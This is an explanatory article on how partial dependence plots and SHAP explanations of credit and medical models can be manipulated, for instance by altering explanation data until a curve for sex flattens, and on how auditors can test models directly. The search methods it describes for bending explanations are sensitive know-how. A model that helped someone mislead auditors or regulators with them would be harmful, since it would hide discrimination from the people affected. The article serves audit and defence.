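# Manipulated global explanations of machine-learning models and how to check them

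## What a global explanation is computed from

A global explanation of a machine-learning model summarizes how the model's output depends on its input features across many cases. The models people most often explain this way score one row of a table at a time. For instance, a lender's model takes features such as an applicant's age, income and employment status and returns a number, which the lender uses to grant or refuse the loan. A learning algorithm fits the model's rule to past cases, and the result may be a combination of a thousand decision trees, which a person can print out and still not understand. Researchers call such a model a black box. They also use the term for a model that might be readable but whose owner won't let anyone inspect it.

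A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation describes the model's overall pattern, such as whether the score rises or falls with age, how much employment matters, and whether sex plays any part. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that no general method summarises the entire behaviour of a black box, which is why most explanation methods are local. Every global explanation therefore omits some of the model's behaviour.

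Most of the methods below are also model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's outputs for inputs the analyst chooses. They work on any model, and the owner can permit them without disclosing the model's code.

A global explanation is computed from the model, f, and the explanation data, X, which consists of the rows on which the analyst computes the summary. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) includes both in its notation for an explanation because a change in either can change the result. A chart titled "effect of age on the credit score" shows what f does on average over the rows of X, so a different X may give a different chart for the same f.

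### Partial dependence

The simplest case is the partial dependence plot (PDP), which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. The analyst picks a feature and a value v, overwrites that feature with v in every row of X, runs the model on all the altered rows and averages the outputs. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. If cᵢ stands for everything in row i except the chosen feature, and X has n rows, the height of the curve at v is

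PD(v) = [ f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, cₙ) ] / n

An invented credit model has two features, age and employment status. It scores employed applicants as age plus 10 and unemployed applicants as 70 minus age. The explanation data contain four applicants.

| Applicant | Age | Employed | Actual score | Score at age 20 | Score at age 40 | Score at age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | yes | 35 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
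| B | 35 | yes | 45 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 50 | yes | 60 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 60 | no | 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | | | 37.5 | **35** | **45** | **55** |

The partial dependence curve for age runs through the three figures in bold. It rises, so a reader would conclude that the model favours older applicants. If applicant C had been unemployed, the averages would all be 40 and the curve would be flat, even though the model would be the same.

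The procedure overwrites the applicants' real ages, so they did not affect the three averages. X contributed only the mix of employed and unemployed people. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues give a starker example, in which the height of the curve depends on the distribution of a feature that the plot does not show. Their model returns 1 when two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For positive values of the first feature, the curve is at 0.5 if the second feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and at 0.75 if it is spread evenly between −1 and 3.

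Overwriting also produces rows that match no real person, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the model's outputs on these rows count equally towards the average. An artificial input that is unlikely to occur among real cases is called an off-distribution query. SHAP and LIME, the two methods described below, also generate such queries.

Averaging can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 observations in which one feature affected the outcome with a slope of 5 for about half the cases and −5 for the rest. They fitted a standard tree-based model, and the PDP for that feature was nearly flat, as if the feature did not matter. They proposed drawing one line per row instead of averaging, and called these lines individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. In the simulation,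 the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group. In the table above, applicants A, B and C share a rising ICE curve and applicant D has a falling one; the PDP is the mean of the four.

The same can happen with real data. In Goldstein and colleagues' model of house prices in Boston, the PDP for the age of the homes was largely flat, perhaps falling slightly. The ICE curves, coloured by number of rooms, suggested that predicted prices rose with age in districts where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few. Friedman himself cautioned that the PDP is a useful summary only when the effect of the chosen feature does not depend too strongly on the other features.

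### Shapley values and SHAP

While a PDP describes one feature at a time, SHAP divides a model's output among all the features. It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for splitting a payoff among the players who jointly produce it. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

The rule requires an output when some features are absent, but a fitted model cannot simply run without one of its inputs. SHAP therefore gives each absent feature its value from another row, called the baseline. The analyst starts with the baseline row, switches the features one at a time to their values in the case being explained, and records the change in the output after each switch. These changes usually depend on the order of switching, so a feature's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders.

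Two features have only two possible orders. In the same credit model, the score to be explained is 70, for an employed 60-year-old, and the baseline is an unemployed 20-year-old, who scores 50.

| Order of switching | Move due to age | Move due to employment |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then employment | 50 to 10: −40 | 10 to 70: +60 |
| Employment, then age | 30 to 70: +40 | 50 to 30: −20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | **0** | **+20** |

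The two values add up to 20, the difference between the scores of 70 and 50. The values always add up to the difference between the baseline output and the output for the case, because the moves in any one order do.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must add up to the output; a missing feature must get zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. Presentations of SHAP rely heavily on this theorem, but as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, the scores are unique only once someone has chosen a value for each subset of features, which depends on how absent features are filled in. In the example, changing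 the baseline to an employed 20-year-old, whose score is 30, gives age +40 and employment 0, and the theorem holds for both these scores and the original ones.

Since any single baseline is somewhat arbitrary, SHAP users normally take many. The rows that supply the substitute values form the background set, and a feature's score is the average of its scores against each row. If the background set consists of the two 20-year-olds just mentioned, age gets +20 and employment +10 for the 60-year-old applicant. These add up to 30, the difference between the applicant's score of 70 and the mean background score of 40.

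Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with an average over rows that resemble the explained case in the features still present. Because this is hard to compute, they approximate it by treating the features as independent and substituting background values, whether or not those values fit the features still present. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) reports that most methods in the widely used SHAP software library substitute values this way. It also notes that when a user supplies more than 100 background rows, several of the library's explainers use only a random sample of 100. These shortcuts are meant to save computation, since the number of possible feature orders grows very quickly as features are added and every substitution requires another query to the model.

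All of this concerns one case. To get a global score, the analyst computes the SHAP values for many cases and averages them, feature by feature. The sum rule carries over:

sum of the global scores = mean output on the explained cases − mean output on the background set

Laberge and colleagues use this to explain differences between groups. If the explained cases are women and the background set is men, the right-hand side is the demographic parity gap, the difference in the model's average output between the two groups. The global scores divide that gap among the features, so an auditor can see how much of it is attributed to sex itself and how much to, say, income. A large score for sex would suggest that the model relies on it directly. If the score were small, the company could argue that the gap comes from features it may legitimately use.

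Many SHAP charts instead show the average magnitude of the SHAP values, with the minus signs dropped. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a bar chart of these averages as standard. They can differ greatly from signed averages, as they do when an unemployed 60-year-old with a score of 10 is added to the example. Against the same background set, this person's age gets −20 and employment −10. Averaged with their signs over the two 60-year-olds, both features correctly score 0, because the mean output is 40 on both the explained cases and the background. Averaged by magnitude, age scores 20 and employment 10. These unsigned averages measure how strongly each feature moves individual scores. Only the signed averages obey the sum rule and account for the gap between the mean output on the explained cases and on the background, so anyone who receives a SHAP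 chart needs to know which kind it is.

### LIME and local scores in bulk

LIME is the other local method common in this literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how it works. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the case to be explained, such as a text with some words deleted, an image with some patches greyed out, or a table row with some values changed. It runs the black box on every copy, then fits a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a handful of features, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The simple model's feature weights are the explanation. The simple model has to match the black box only near that one case, and the paper states explicitly that a good match there does not imply a good match elsewhere.

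For that reason a single LIME or SHAP explanation is poor evidence about a model as a whole, but a few hundred together are better evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues propose to give a "global understanding" of a model by explaining a set of cases chosen to cover the features that matter most across the data without repeating one another. They tested the general idea on an image classifier that they had deliberately trained, on 20 pictures, to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the explanations for the same ten images, none of which revealed the rule on its own, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

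Lundberg and colleagues did this on a larger scale with a model of mortality risk, using data on 14,407 people and 79 features. They plotted each person's SHAP value for a feature as a separate dot. Some medical measurements had low average importance but a very large effect on the predicted risk for a few people, which a bar chart of averages would have hidden.

Auditors also use collections like these to infer what a model ignores. If a sensitive feature that the model is not supposed to use, such as race or sex, gets almost no credit in case after case, the natural conclusion is that the model ignores it. That conclusion depends on which cases were chosen, which values replaced absent features, and what the model outputs for inputs that no real person ever submitted.

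### Who supplies the model and the data

The audited party is the organisation whose model is being examined, for example a bank. The auditor is whoever judges the model from outside, such as a regulator, a court's expert or a consultant. The people affected are those the model helps to make decisions about, and they seldom see more than their own result. Bordt and colleagues observe that the party providing an explanation is typically the one that built the system. This does no harm when a team debugs its own model, since everyone involved wants the truth about it, but when a rejected applicant suspects discrimination, the bank has an interest in an explanation that nobody can use against it. The audited party may also supply X, and it may supply f by running the queries itself or giving the auditor access to a copy.

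An analyst can compute a PDP or a set of SHAP values on any table X with the right columns. X is easily confused with the training data, the past cases with known outcomes from which the learning algorithm produced f, because the two are often the same rows. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, compute their curves on the data to which they fitted the model, but the formulas don't require this.

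The distinction between training data and explanation data matters because "poisoning" can mean corrupting either one. In most writing on computer security, it means corrupting the training data, so that the algorithm learns a different model and real decisions change. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) uses the word for corrupting the explanation data after training is over. This changes the explanation but leaves the model and all its decisions as they were, so a test of the model's accuracy on real applicants would give the same result before and after.

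## Deciding what an explanation could prove and who controls its inputs

A bank that faces a complaint of sex discrimination might answer with a flat partial dependence plot for sex, or with a SHAP chart on which the bar for sex is barely visible. Before asking whether anyone tampered with the chart, an auditor should write down the claim it is supposed to support. There are at least four candidates:

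1. The model does not use sex at all.
2. The model uses sex, but only a little on average.
3. Men and women receive similar outcomes.
4. The model that makes the real decisions behaves like the one the auditor examined.

### What an honest chart supports

Suppose the credit model from the previous section also deducts 10 points from employed women, adds 10 points to unemployed women, and leaves men's scores unchanged. Half the applicants of each sex are employed, and their ages are similar. In the PDP for sex, the deductions and additions cancel, so the plot is flat. Yet changing any applicant's recorded sex would move their score by 10 points.

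The claim that the model does not use sex means that f(s, c) = f(s′, c) for every pair of values s and s′ of the sensitive feature and every combination c of the other features. A PDP shows only an average over the combinations in X, so effects of +10 and −10 can cancel out. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) explains that if s contributes a separate term that the other features do not affect, the PDP recovers that term up to a constant. In that case, a flat curve does mean that the feature has no effect over the plotted range. But the averaged curve does not show whether the model has this form, so the auditor has to learn that from the model's design.

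SHAP does somewhat better than the PDP on the example. Against a background set with equal numbers of employed men, unemployed men, employed women and unemployed women, each applicant's SHAP value for sex is either 2.5 or −2.5. The signed average is 0, as with the PDP, but the average magnitude is 2.5. That is only a quarter of the 10-point change from switching the applicant's sex directly. Half of the effect is lost because half of the background rows have the same sex as the applicant, and SHAP assigns half of the remainder to employment.

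Both kinds of chart are better suited to supporting the claim that a model makes little use of a feature on average, provided everyone agrees on which average. A PDP averages positive and negative effects together, so opposite effects cancel. A chart of average SHAP magnitudes avoids that cancellation between cases but can hide a large effect on a few people. If a model took 100 points from one woman in a hundred because of her sex, the average loss among women would be one point.

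Whether men and women get similar outcomes is a separate question from whether the model uses sex, and the auditor can answer it without an explanation by comparing the two groups' average scores. In the example those averages are equal, although the model uses sex in every case. A model that ignores sex but rewards income will give women lower average scores if the women who apply earn less, even though its PDP for sex is flat. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) similarly separates fair outcomes from fair reasoning. It gives the example of two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income.

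Neither a PDP nor a SHAP score can show whether the deployed model behaves like the examined one. Both are calculated from the outputs of whichever model was queried, and they contain no information about where that model came from.

### Many models fit one harmless chart

In the example above, the flat curve came from unmanipulated data. Now suppose that nine in ten real applicants are employed. A PDP computed on a fair sample of them puts women 8 points below men, because it averages nine deductions of 10 points with one addition of 10 points. If the bank instead supplies explanation data in which only half the people are employed, the curve is flat again. It would also be flat if the model ignored sex, or if the bank gave the auditor a copy of the model without the adjustment for women.

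An explanation depends on both the model f and the data X, so many pairs of f and X produce the same harmless-looking chart. Some pairs contain a harmless model, while others contain a harmful model and rows that someone chose to make it look harmless. An auditor cannot tell from the chart alone which pair produced it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a related result about local scores. It covers every method whose scores add up to the difference between the output and the average background output, and which, when a model is a plain sum of one-feature terms, scores each feature by its own term. SHAP is one such method. The question is how the model behaves when one feature of one case changes slightly, for instance whether the output responds to it at all. Suppose an auditor uses only the scores to decide whether a model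 is sensitive to the feature. Let sensitivity be the probability of catching a sensitive model, and specificity the probability of clearing an insensitive one, each taken for the model on which the auditor's rule does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves one half for both, so no rule that uses only the scores can guarantee better performance than guessing.

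The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the case and any chosen SHAP score for the feature. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the model at background values far from the case, so the model can be changed there until the score equals the chosen number, without altering its behaviour nearby. Two models can therefore receive identical scores although one rises with the feature and the other falls. This undermines inferences like one Bilodeau and colleagues cite, from a study of clinical-trial eligibility rules, which concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's overall survival result.

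The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which include ordinary neural networks but exclude linear models. The feature must also have more than a few possible values, so the theorem covers age or income but not sex recorded as one of two values. It concerns single cases, whereas a global chart averages many. It also describes a worst case, which real training might rarely produce.

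Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and compared the explanation scores for 20 cases with how the output changed when they changed the features. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all the experiments, both on whether an output responds to a feature and on whether raising the feature raises the output. LIME and other methods that use only inputs near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. So explanations can mislead even when the model was not built to deceive, at least for questions about small changes to single cases.

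### Why guilt is easier to show than innocence

A single pair of queries can refute the claim that a model does not use sex. The auditor takes a real applicant's record, changes only the recorded sex, and submits both versions. If the scores differ, the model depends on sex for that applicant. Flat charts cannot rescue the claim, because it was about every case.

Choosing which rows to use cannot create a slope in the PDP for a feature the model ignores. If a model ignores sex, it gives the same answer on every row whether sex is set to male or female, so its PDP for sex is flat for any X. A slope in that plot therefore proves that the model that answered the queries uses sex somewhere. A nonzero SHAP value proves the same if the software substitutes background values directly and computes the scores exactly. It is not proof if the software uses the version of SHAP that averages over rows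 resembling the case, because that version can give a large score to a completely irrelevant feature, as Bilodeau and colleagues note from earlier work.

Incriminating evidence still needs interpretation. If the table also records family roles, switching sex alone may create a female husband, and the bank can reply that its model never scores such a person. The resulting change in the model's output may also be only a hundredth of a point. A model that passes the test may still discriminate through a proxy, such as a postcode that closely tracks race.

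Exonerating evidence is weaker because it has to cover the cases nobody tried. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a direct test in which the auditor tries n random values of a feature within a distance δ of the original and raises the alarm if the output moves by more than ε. The test never accuses an insensitive model. If L is the fastest rate at which the output can change with the feature, the test catches a sensitive model with probability

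1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ

For an output change of 1%, a feature change of 5% and L equal to 1, the formula gives about 92% after five queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features together. The guarantee also depends on L, the limit on the model's rate of change. A model that jumps at a threshold, as any yes-or-no decision does, has no such limit, and the auditor can miss the jump.

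With a two-valued feature such as sex, there is only one alternative to try for each person, so an auditor only has to choose which people to test. If she draws 300 real applicants at random, switches the sex of each and sees no change in the model's output, she can be 95% confident that the switch would change the output for fewer than 1% of such applicants. This supports the claim that the model makes little use of sex on average, and unlike a flat curve, it comes with a stated margin. It does not establish that the model never uses sex, and it is worthless if the answers came from a different model.

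### Who can change what

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, survey more than 50 papers and describe the ten most common attacks by what the attacker changes: the data, the model, both, or the explanation method. Some attacks change a single input slightly, so that its explanation changes while the prediction stays about the same. Others change the whole dataset used to compute the explanation. An attacker can also corrupt the training data to produce a different model or to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input. With one kind of backdoor, the pattern changes the prediction but the explanation still looks normal. Only one of the ten attacks replaces the explanation method, and the replacement follows the model's outputs closely but gives misleading reasons for them.

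All ten involve tampering. Bordt and colleagues add that an explanation provider can often get a convenient result simply by choosing among respectable options, and the table below includes that possibility.

| Ingredient | Who may control it | What control permits | Effect on real decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The audited party, a data vendor, or anyone able to insert records | Teaching the model a different rule or a hidden trigger | Can change them |
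| Explanation data | Whoever supplies the rows, often the audited party | Altering or selecting rows until a curve flattens or a score shrinks | None |
| The model's answers | Whoever runs the model or hands over a copy | Answering from a different model, or giving harmless answers to artificial inputs only | None, or almost none |
| The explainer's settings | Whoever runs the software | Choosing the background size, the random sample or LIME's neighbourhood to suit the result | None |
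| The choice of explanation | Whoever writes the report | Trying several methods and showing the mildest, or offering a simple imitation of the model instead | None |

The last column shows why ordinary monitoring of decisions and error rates misses most of these manipulations. Corrupted training data is the exception, and an unmanipulated explanation of the resulting model may also reveal the change.

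Different parties may also control different inputs. A vendor may own the model, a consultant may run the explainer and the bank may supply the rows. The bank can then change the chart without touching the model. To fill in the second column for a particular case, an auditor can ask who supplied each input and whether anyone else has checked it.

### An auditor who chooses the data and the model

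If the trouble comes from the audited party's control over f and X, the auditor could take control of both. She would draw a random sample of real applicants herself and query the model that makes the decisions.

This defeats two of the tricks above. In the example where nine in ten applicants are employed, her own sample would reveal the 8-point gap, and a sanitised copy of the model would not help the bank. Cancellation would still work. If half of the real applicants were employed, the curve would be flat even on a fair sample, even though the model used sex in every case.

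Another gap remains even when X and f are both fixed, because a PDP or SHAP calculation still queries the model on artificial inputs outside the data distribution. Two models can agree on every real applicant yet differ on those inputs. Xin and colleagues exploit this with a model that departs from its normal behaviour only on the unlikely rows a PDP creates, so inspecting the dataset does not reveal the manipulation.

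The same gap can appear even when nobody intends to deceive. Bordt and colleagues fitted a linear model and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to the same data on diabetes patients. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for patients on whom they agreed. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels.

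The reply is therefore partly right. An auditor who fixes the data and the model can trust a PDP much more as a description of average effects, especially if she confirms it by changing the feature's value in real cases. But this still doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. She also may not need the PDP, since anyone with this much access can test the model's decisions directly.

### The case against explanations from an interested party

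Bordt and colleagues centre their criticism on that last point. They focus on what they call adversarial contexts, such as a dispute between a bank and a rejected applicant. An examiner must be able to query the model to check that an explanation has anything to do with it. Once she can, they argue, she should ignore the explanation and measure discrimination on her own reference data.

Their philosophical argument starts from the point that someone who wants to contest a refusal, or to do better next time, needs a true explanation. A human witness can be expected to give the real reason, but a complicated model generally has no single real reason for an output, only many possible summaries of how the output varies. A summary can also mention only the model's features, so if a medical model has no record of smoking, an explanation may point to age when smoking caused the disease. They also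 doubt that recipients can rely on trust, because a provider has reason to be truthful only if the recipient can test what it says and the two will keep dealing with each other. A rejected applicant usually gets one explanation and can't test it.

Because no explanation is uniquely correct, the provider can choose among several. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction for one person and got markedly different rankings of the features. They also looked at counterfactual explanations, which are changes that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. An examiner with the source code and training data could rule out a rigged implementation of the explainer, but would struggle to show that one reasonable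 model or setting was more correct than another.

Much of this carries over to global explanations, since the provider can choose the method, the settings and the reference data there too. But once f and X are fixed, a PDP has a definite value that another analyst can recompute, so the provider's choice is more about whether to present a PDP, and on which rows, than about the height of the curve. The advice to ignore explanations also seems too strong where testing is expensive. An explanation that gives sex or postcode a large score is a good lead even when it comes from an interested party, because that party had a strong reason to avoid producing it. Bordt and colleagues leave open how much of what is legally relevant an examiner can assess by querying alone.

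Popoola and Sheppard go further and state that explanations computed after the fact are structurally incapable of certifying fair reasoning. They argue that such fairness concerns what would happen under an intervention, which observed data cannot settle without causal assumptions. This argument is persuasive for questions about causes in the world, such as whether a woman's lower income itself reflects discrimination. It is less persuasive for the narrower question of whether f responds to s, because an auditor with query access can change s herself.

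### Where regulators already rely on them

US insurance regulation is a clear example of an official process that uses such charts. Insurers file their rating plans with state regulators, and the regulators' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), publishes guidance for reviewing the models behind them. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) covers random forests and gradient boosting machines, two kinds of model built from many decision trees, in personal car and home insurance. According to Xin and colleagues, under this guidance, insurers that use tree-based models are expected to provide interpretability plots showing how each predictor relates to the outcome, and to give a rational explanation for what the plots show. They add that insurers should supply variable importance charts.

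The appendix is guidance, and not every item in it is required for every filing. It ranks information in four levels. Level 1 is what a regulator needs to begin a review, including the sources of the data and how any outside data was checked for obvious correlation with protected classes. Level 4 is for serious unresolved concerns, such as that rates may be unfairly discriminatory. It includes the datasets that would let a regulator compare each variable before and after the insurer's cleaning. According to the appendix, many regulators might never request these datasets and do not intend to reconstruct an insurer's model.

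In a routine filing, the insurer may control every item in the table above. A plot it submits can help a regulator judge whether an average relationship makes sense, for example whether predicted claims fall as drivers gain experience. But the plot is poor evidence that the model ignores a feature or treats groups alike.

Central review does not fill that gap. A June 2025 draft manual (NAIC, 2025) describes the technical reports that NAIC staff prepare for states. The staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and they do not separately analyze correlation with unlawful characteristics or disparate impact (unequal effects on protected groups). They leave those judgments to the state. The draft's checklist of supporting information covered only generalized linear models, an older and simpler type, and checklists for other models were still to come.

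European law puts more weight on the word "explanation" but doesn't say which technique would satisfy it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, organisations that make certain automated decisions about people must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Bordt and colleagues also examined a draft of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Article 13 of the draft required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users, meaning the organisations deploying them, to interpret their output. They concluded that this was a duty of transparency, but arguably not a duty to explain in the computer scientist's sense. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with changes, including a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, so their reading does not settle what the law now requires. Anyone relying on the Act needs the final text, as amended, and the date the relevant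 duty takes effect.

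## Checking a partial dependence plot made from supplied data

In the credit example, the bank could flatten the curve for sex by changing the mix of employed and unemployed applicants. Nobody can work out such a change by hand for a black-box model with dozens of features, but Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek showed that a computer search can find one.

### How the search bends a curve

The attacker leaves the model alone. He also leaves the plotted feature's column alone, since the PDP overwrites it anyway, and alters the other columns. This can change the shape of the curve only if the model combines the plotted feature with at least one of them. One of the paper's two test datasets comes from a formula of Friedman's, in which every feature lies between 0 and 1:

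y = 10 sin(π x₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

Suppose a model has learned this formula exactly and an analyst plots x₁. If every x₂ in the explanation data were 0, the sine term would vanish and the curve would be flat. If every x₂ were 1, the curve would climb by 10 until x₁ reached 0.5 and then fall back to its starting value. Changes to x₃, x₄ or x₅ would only shift the whole curve up or down.

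To find useful alterations automatically, the search needs a score to improve. Let PD(v) be the height of the curve on the original rows and PD\*(v) its height on the altered rows. In a targeted attack, the attacker draws the curve T(v) that he would like, such as a flat line, and the search tries to minimise the average, over all plotted values v, of

(PD\*(v) − T(v))²

In what the paper calls a robustness check there is no target. The search tries to get as far as possible from the original curve, so it maximises the average of

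(PD\*(v) − PD(v))²

An honest analyst might run this second search on her own plot to learn how much its shape depends on her data.

In the robustness check, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek centre both curves before comparing them, by subtracting each curve's mean height. Without this step, the search mostly found data that raised or lowered the model's average prediction. Such data moves the whole curve up or down but hardly changes its shape, which is what people read from a PDP.

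They tried two search methods. One, a gradient search, calculates how a tiny change to each cell of the table would affect the score, adjusts all the cells in the direction that improves it, and repeats. It is efficient, but it needs a model whose output varies smoothly with its inputs, and access to the rates at which it varies. It therefore suits neural networks but can't be used on decision trees.

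A genetic search needs only the model's outputs. It starts with many copies of the dataset, adds random noise to them, swaps columns between copies, recomputes the PDP for each copy and favours the best-scoring copies in the next round. The attacker can hold chosen columns fixed and keep every value within its original range, which avoids impossible values for measurements such as blood pressure. Because the search only has to compute the explanation, an attacker can also use it to manipulate SHAP explanations.

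### Which models gave way

The other dataset concerned heart disease and had 5 continuous and 8 categorical features. In the main experiments, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek plotted x₁ for the Friedman data and age for the heart data, and let the search alter only continuous columns. The table gives the genetic search's average score in six robustness checks on each type of model. A higher score means the curve moved further. Scores in different columns are not comparable, because the outputs have different ranges and the paper multiplies the scores by different factors.

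| Model | Friedman data (× 1,000) | Heart data (× 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0 | 2 |
| Random forest | 152 | 20 |
| Gradient boosting machine | 127 | 77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 164 | 133 |
| Neural network | 269 | 501 |
| Decision tree | 332 | 798 |
| Support vector machine | 576 | 451 |

The result for the linear model has to be zero because a linear model adds a separate term for each feature. Changing the other columns can shift its PDP up or down but can't change its shape, and centring removes the shift. The more freely a model combines features, the more an attacker can change the shape of its PDP.

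Model size also mattered, but its effect varied by model. As the gradient boosting machine grew from 10 to 320 trees, its score rose from 57 to 210 on the Friedman data and from 1 to 321 on the heart data. Adding trees to the random forest left its score at roughly 200 to 230 on the Friedman data but lowered it from 62 to 13 on the heart data. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek suggest that a model too simple for its task can also have an unstable explanation.

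They then added columns of pure noise to the data before fitting neural networks. With eight noise columns, the score of a network with three layers of 32 neurons rose from 98 to 176 on the Friedman data and from 41 to 227 on the heart data. Irrelevant columns give the attacker more cells to alter, and if a network has picked up accidental patterns in them, its predictions will change when those cells do. On the Friedman data, however, the score of a network with a single layer of 128 neurons fell from 54 to 39.

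These scores are averages of squared distances, so undoing the multiplication and taking the square root makes them easier to interpret. The decision tree's 798 on the heart data corresponds to a typical movement of about 0.03 in a predicted probability. The support vector machine's 576 on the Friedman data corresponds to about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 30. The ranking of models is informative, but these untargeted searches moved the curves only modestly.

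The paper's examples with a support vector machine are more worrying. By altering two columns of the heart data, the search produced one PDP in which the predicted outcome rose with age and another in which it fell. By altering three columns, it produced two different plots for sex. The curve was level at about 0.5 in the plot meant to deceive an auditor who believes the model should ignore sex, and reached about 0.7 in the one meant to make the model look unfair. Baniecki and Biecek reuse the sex example in their survey to show that the same attack can hide a feature's contribution or raise suspicion about it.

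Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek used the Jensen-Shannon distance to measure how much the data had changed. This distance is the square root of the average of two logarithmic differences, each between one of the distributions and an even mixture of both. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The mean distance was 0.027 for the rising age curve, 0.021 for the falling one, 0.026 for the concealed sex effect and 0.023 for the exaggerated one.

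Those small numbers are averages over columns, but the paper does not specify which ones. If they cover all 13, including the 10 or 11 that nobody altered, the altered columns moved by about 0.10 to 0.18 on average, and an auditor who plotted those columns next to genuine ones might notice. If the averages cover only the altered columns, the changes are smaller and she might miss them.

The experiments have other limits. The datasets were small, although Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek point out that analysts often compute PDPs on only 100 to 1,000 rows. They left out Adult and COMPAS, which fairness researchers often use, because most of the features in them are categorical. The search changes values in small steps, which is impossible for features such as job title or marital status. They also assume that the auditor does not have the original data, and they did not test whether she could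 detect the alteration. They report no case of anyone altering data this way in practice, and they hope that nobody is doing so.

### A flat curve from three altered rows

The same-sign model from the first section, which outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise, is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose x₂ is positive in eight of ten true rows and negative in the other two. When the analyst sets x₁ to a negative value in every row, only the two rows with a negative x₂ give 1, so the curve is at 0.2. When she sets x₁ to a positive value, the other eight rows give 1 and the curve is at 0.8.

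The attacker now makes x₂ negative in three of the eight positive rows.

| Explanation data | Rows with x₂ positive | Rows with x₂ negative | Curve at negative x₁ | Curve at positive x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rows | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Altered rows | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The PDP is flat even though x₁ has the largest possible effect in every row: switching its sign changes the output from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The ten ICE curves, which each show one row, therefore all jump by 1. Five jump up and five jump down, so the jumps cancel out in the average.

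### How far altered data can move a curve

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues proved a limit on this kind of manipulation. The limit uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities for each possible outcome. In the example, the probability that x₂ is positive changes from 0.8 to 0.5, and the probability that it is negative from 0.2 to 0.5, so the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

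For the general case, let c stand for a combination of all the features except the plotted one. Let p(c) be its probability in the original data and p\*(c) its probability in the altered data. Each PDP is an average of f(v, c) weighted by these probabilities, so

PD(v) − PD\*(v) = Σ f(v, c) · [p(c) − p\*(c)]

where Σ adds up over every combination c. If the model's output never lies further than B from zero, then replacing each f(v, c) with B and each difference in brackets with its absolute value can only make the total larger. This gives

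|PD(v) − PD\*(v)| ≤ B · Σ |p(c) − p\*(c)| = 2B · TV

where TV is the total variation distance. For a model that outputs probabilities, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues take B = 1. In the example the bound is then 0.6, twice the actual change of 0.3.

One can do better by subtracting a constant. If g = f − 0.5, both PDPs drop by 0.5 and the difference between them stays the same. But outputs that ran from 0 to 1 now run from −0.5 to 0.5, so B = 0.5 and the bound becomes

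|PD(v) − PD\*(v)| ≤ TV

In the example, this bound is 0.3, which equals the change that occurred. No tighter bound that depends only on TV holds for every model with outputs between 0 and 1.

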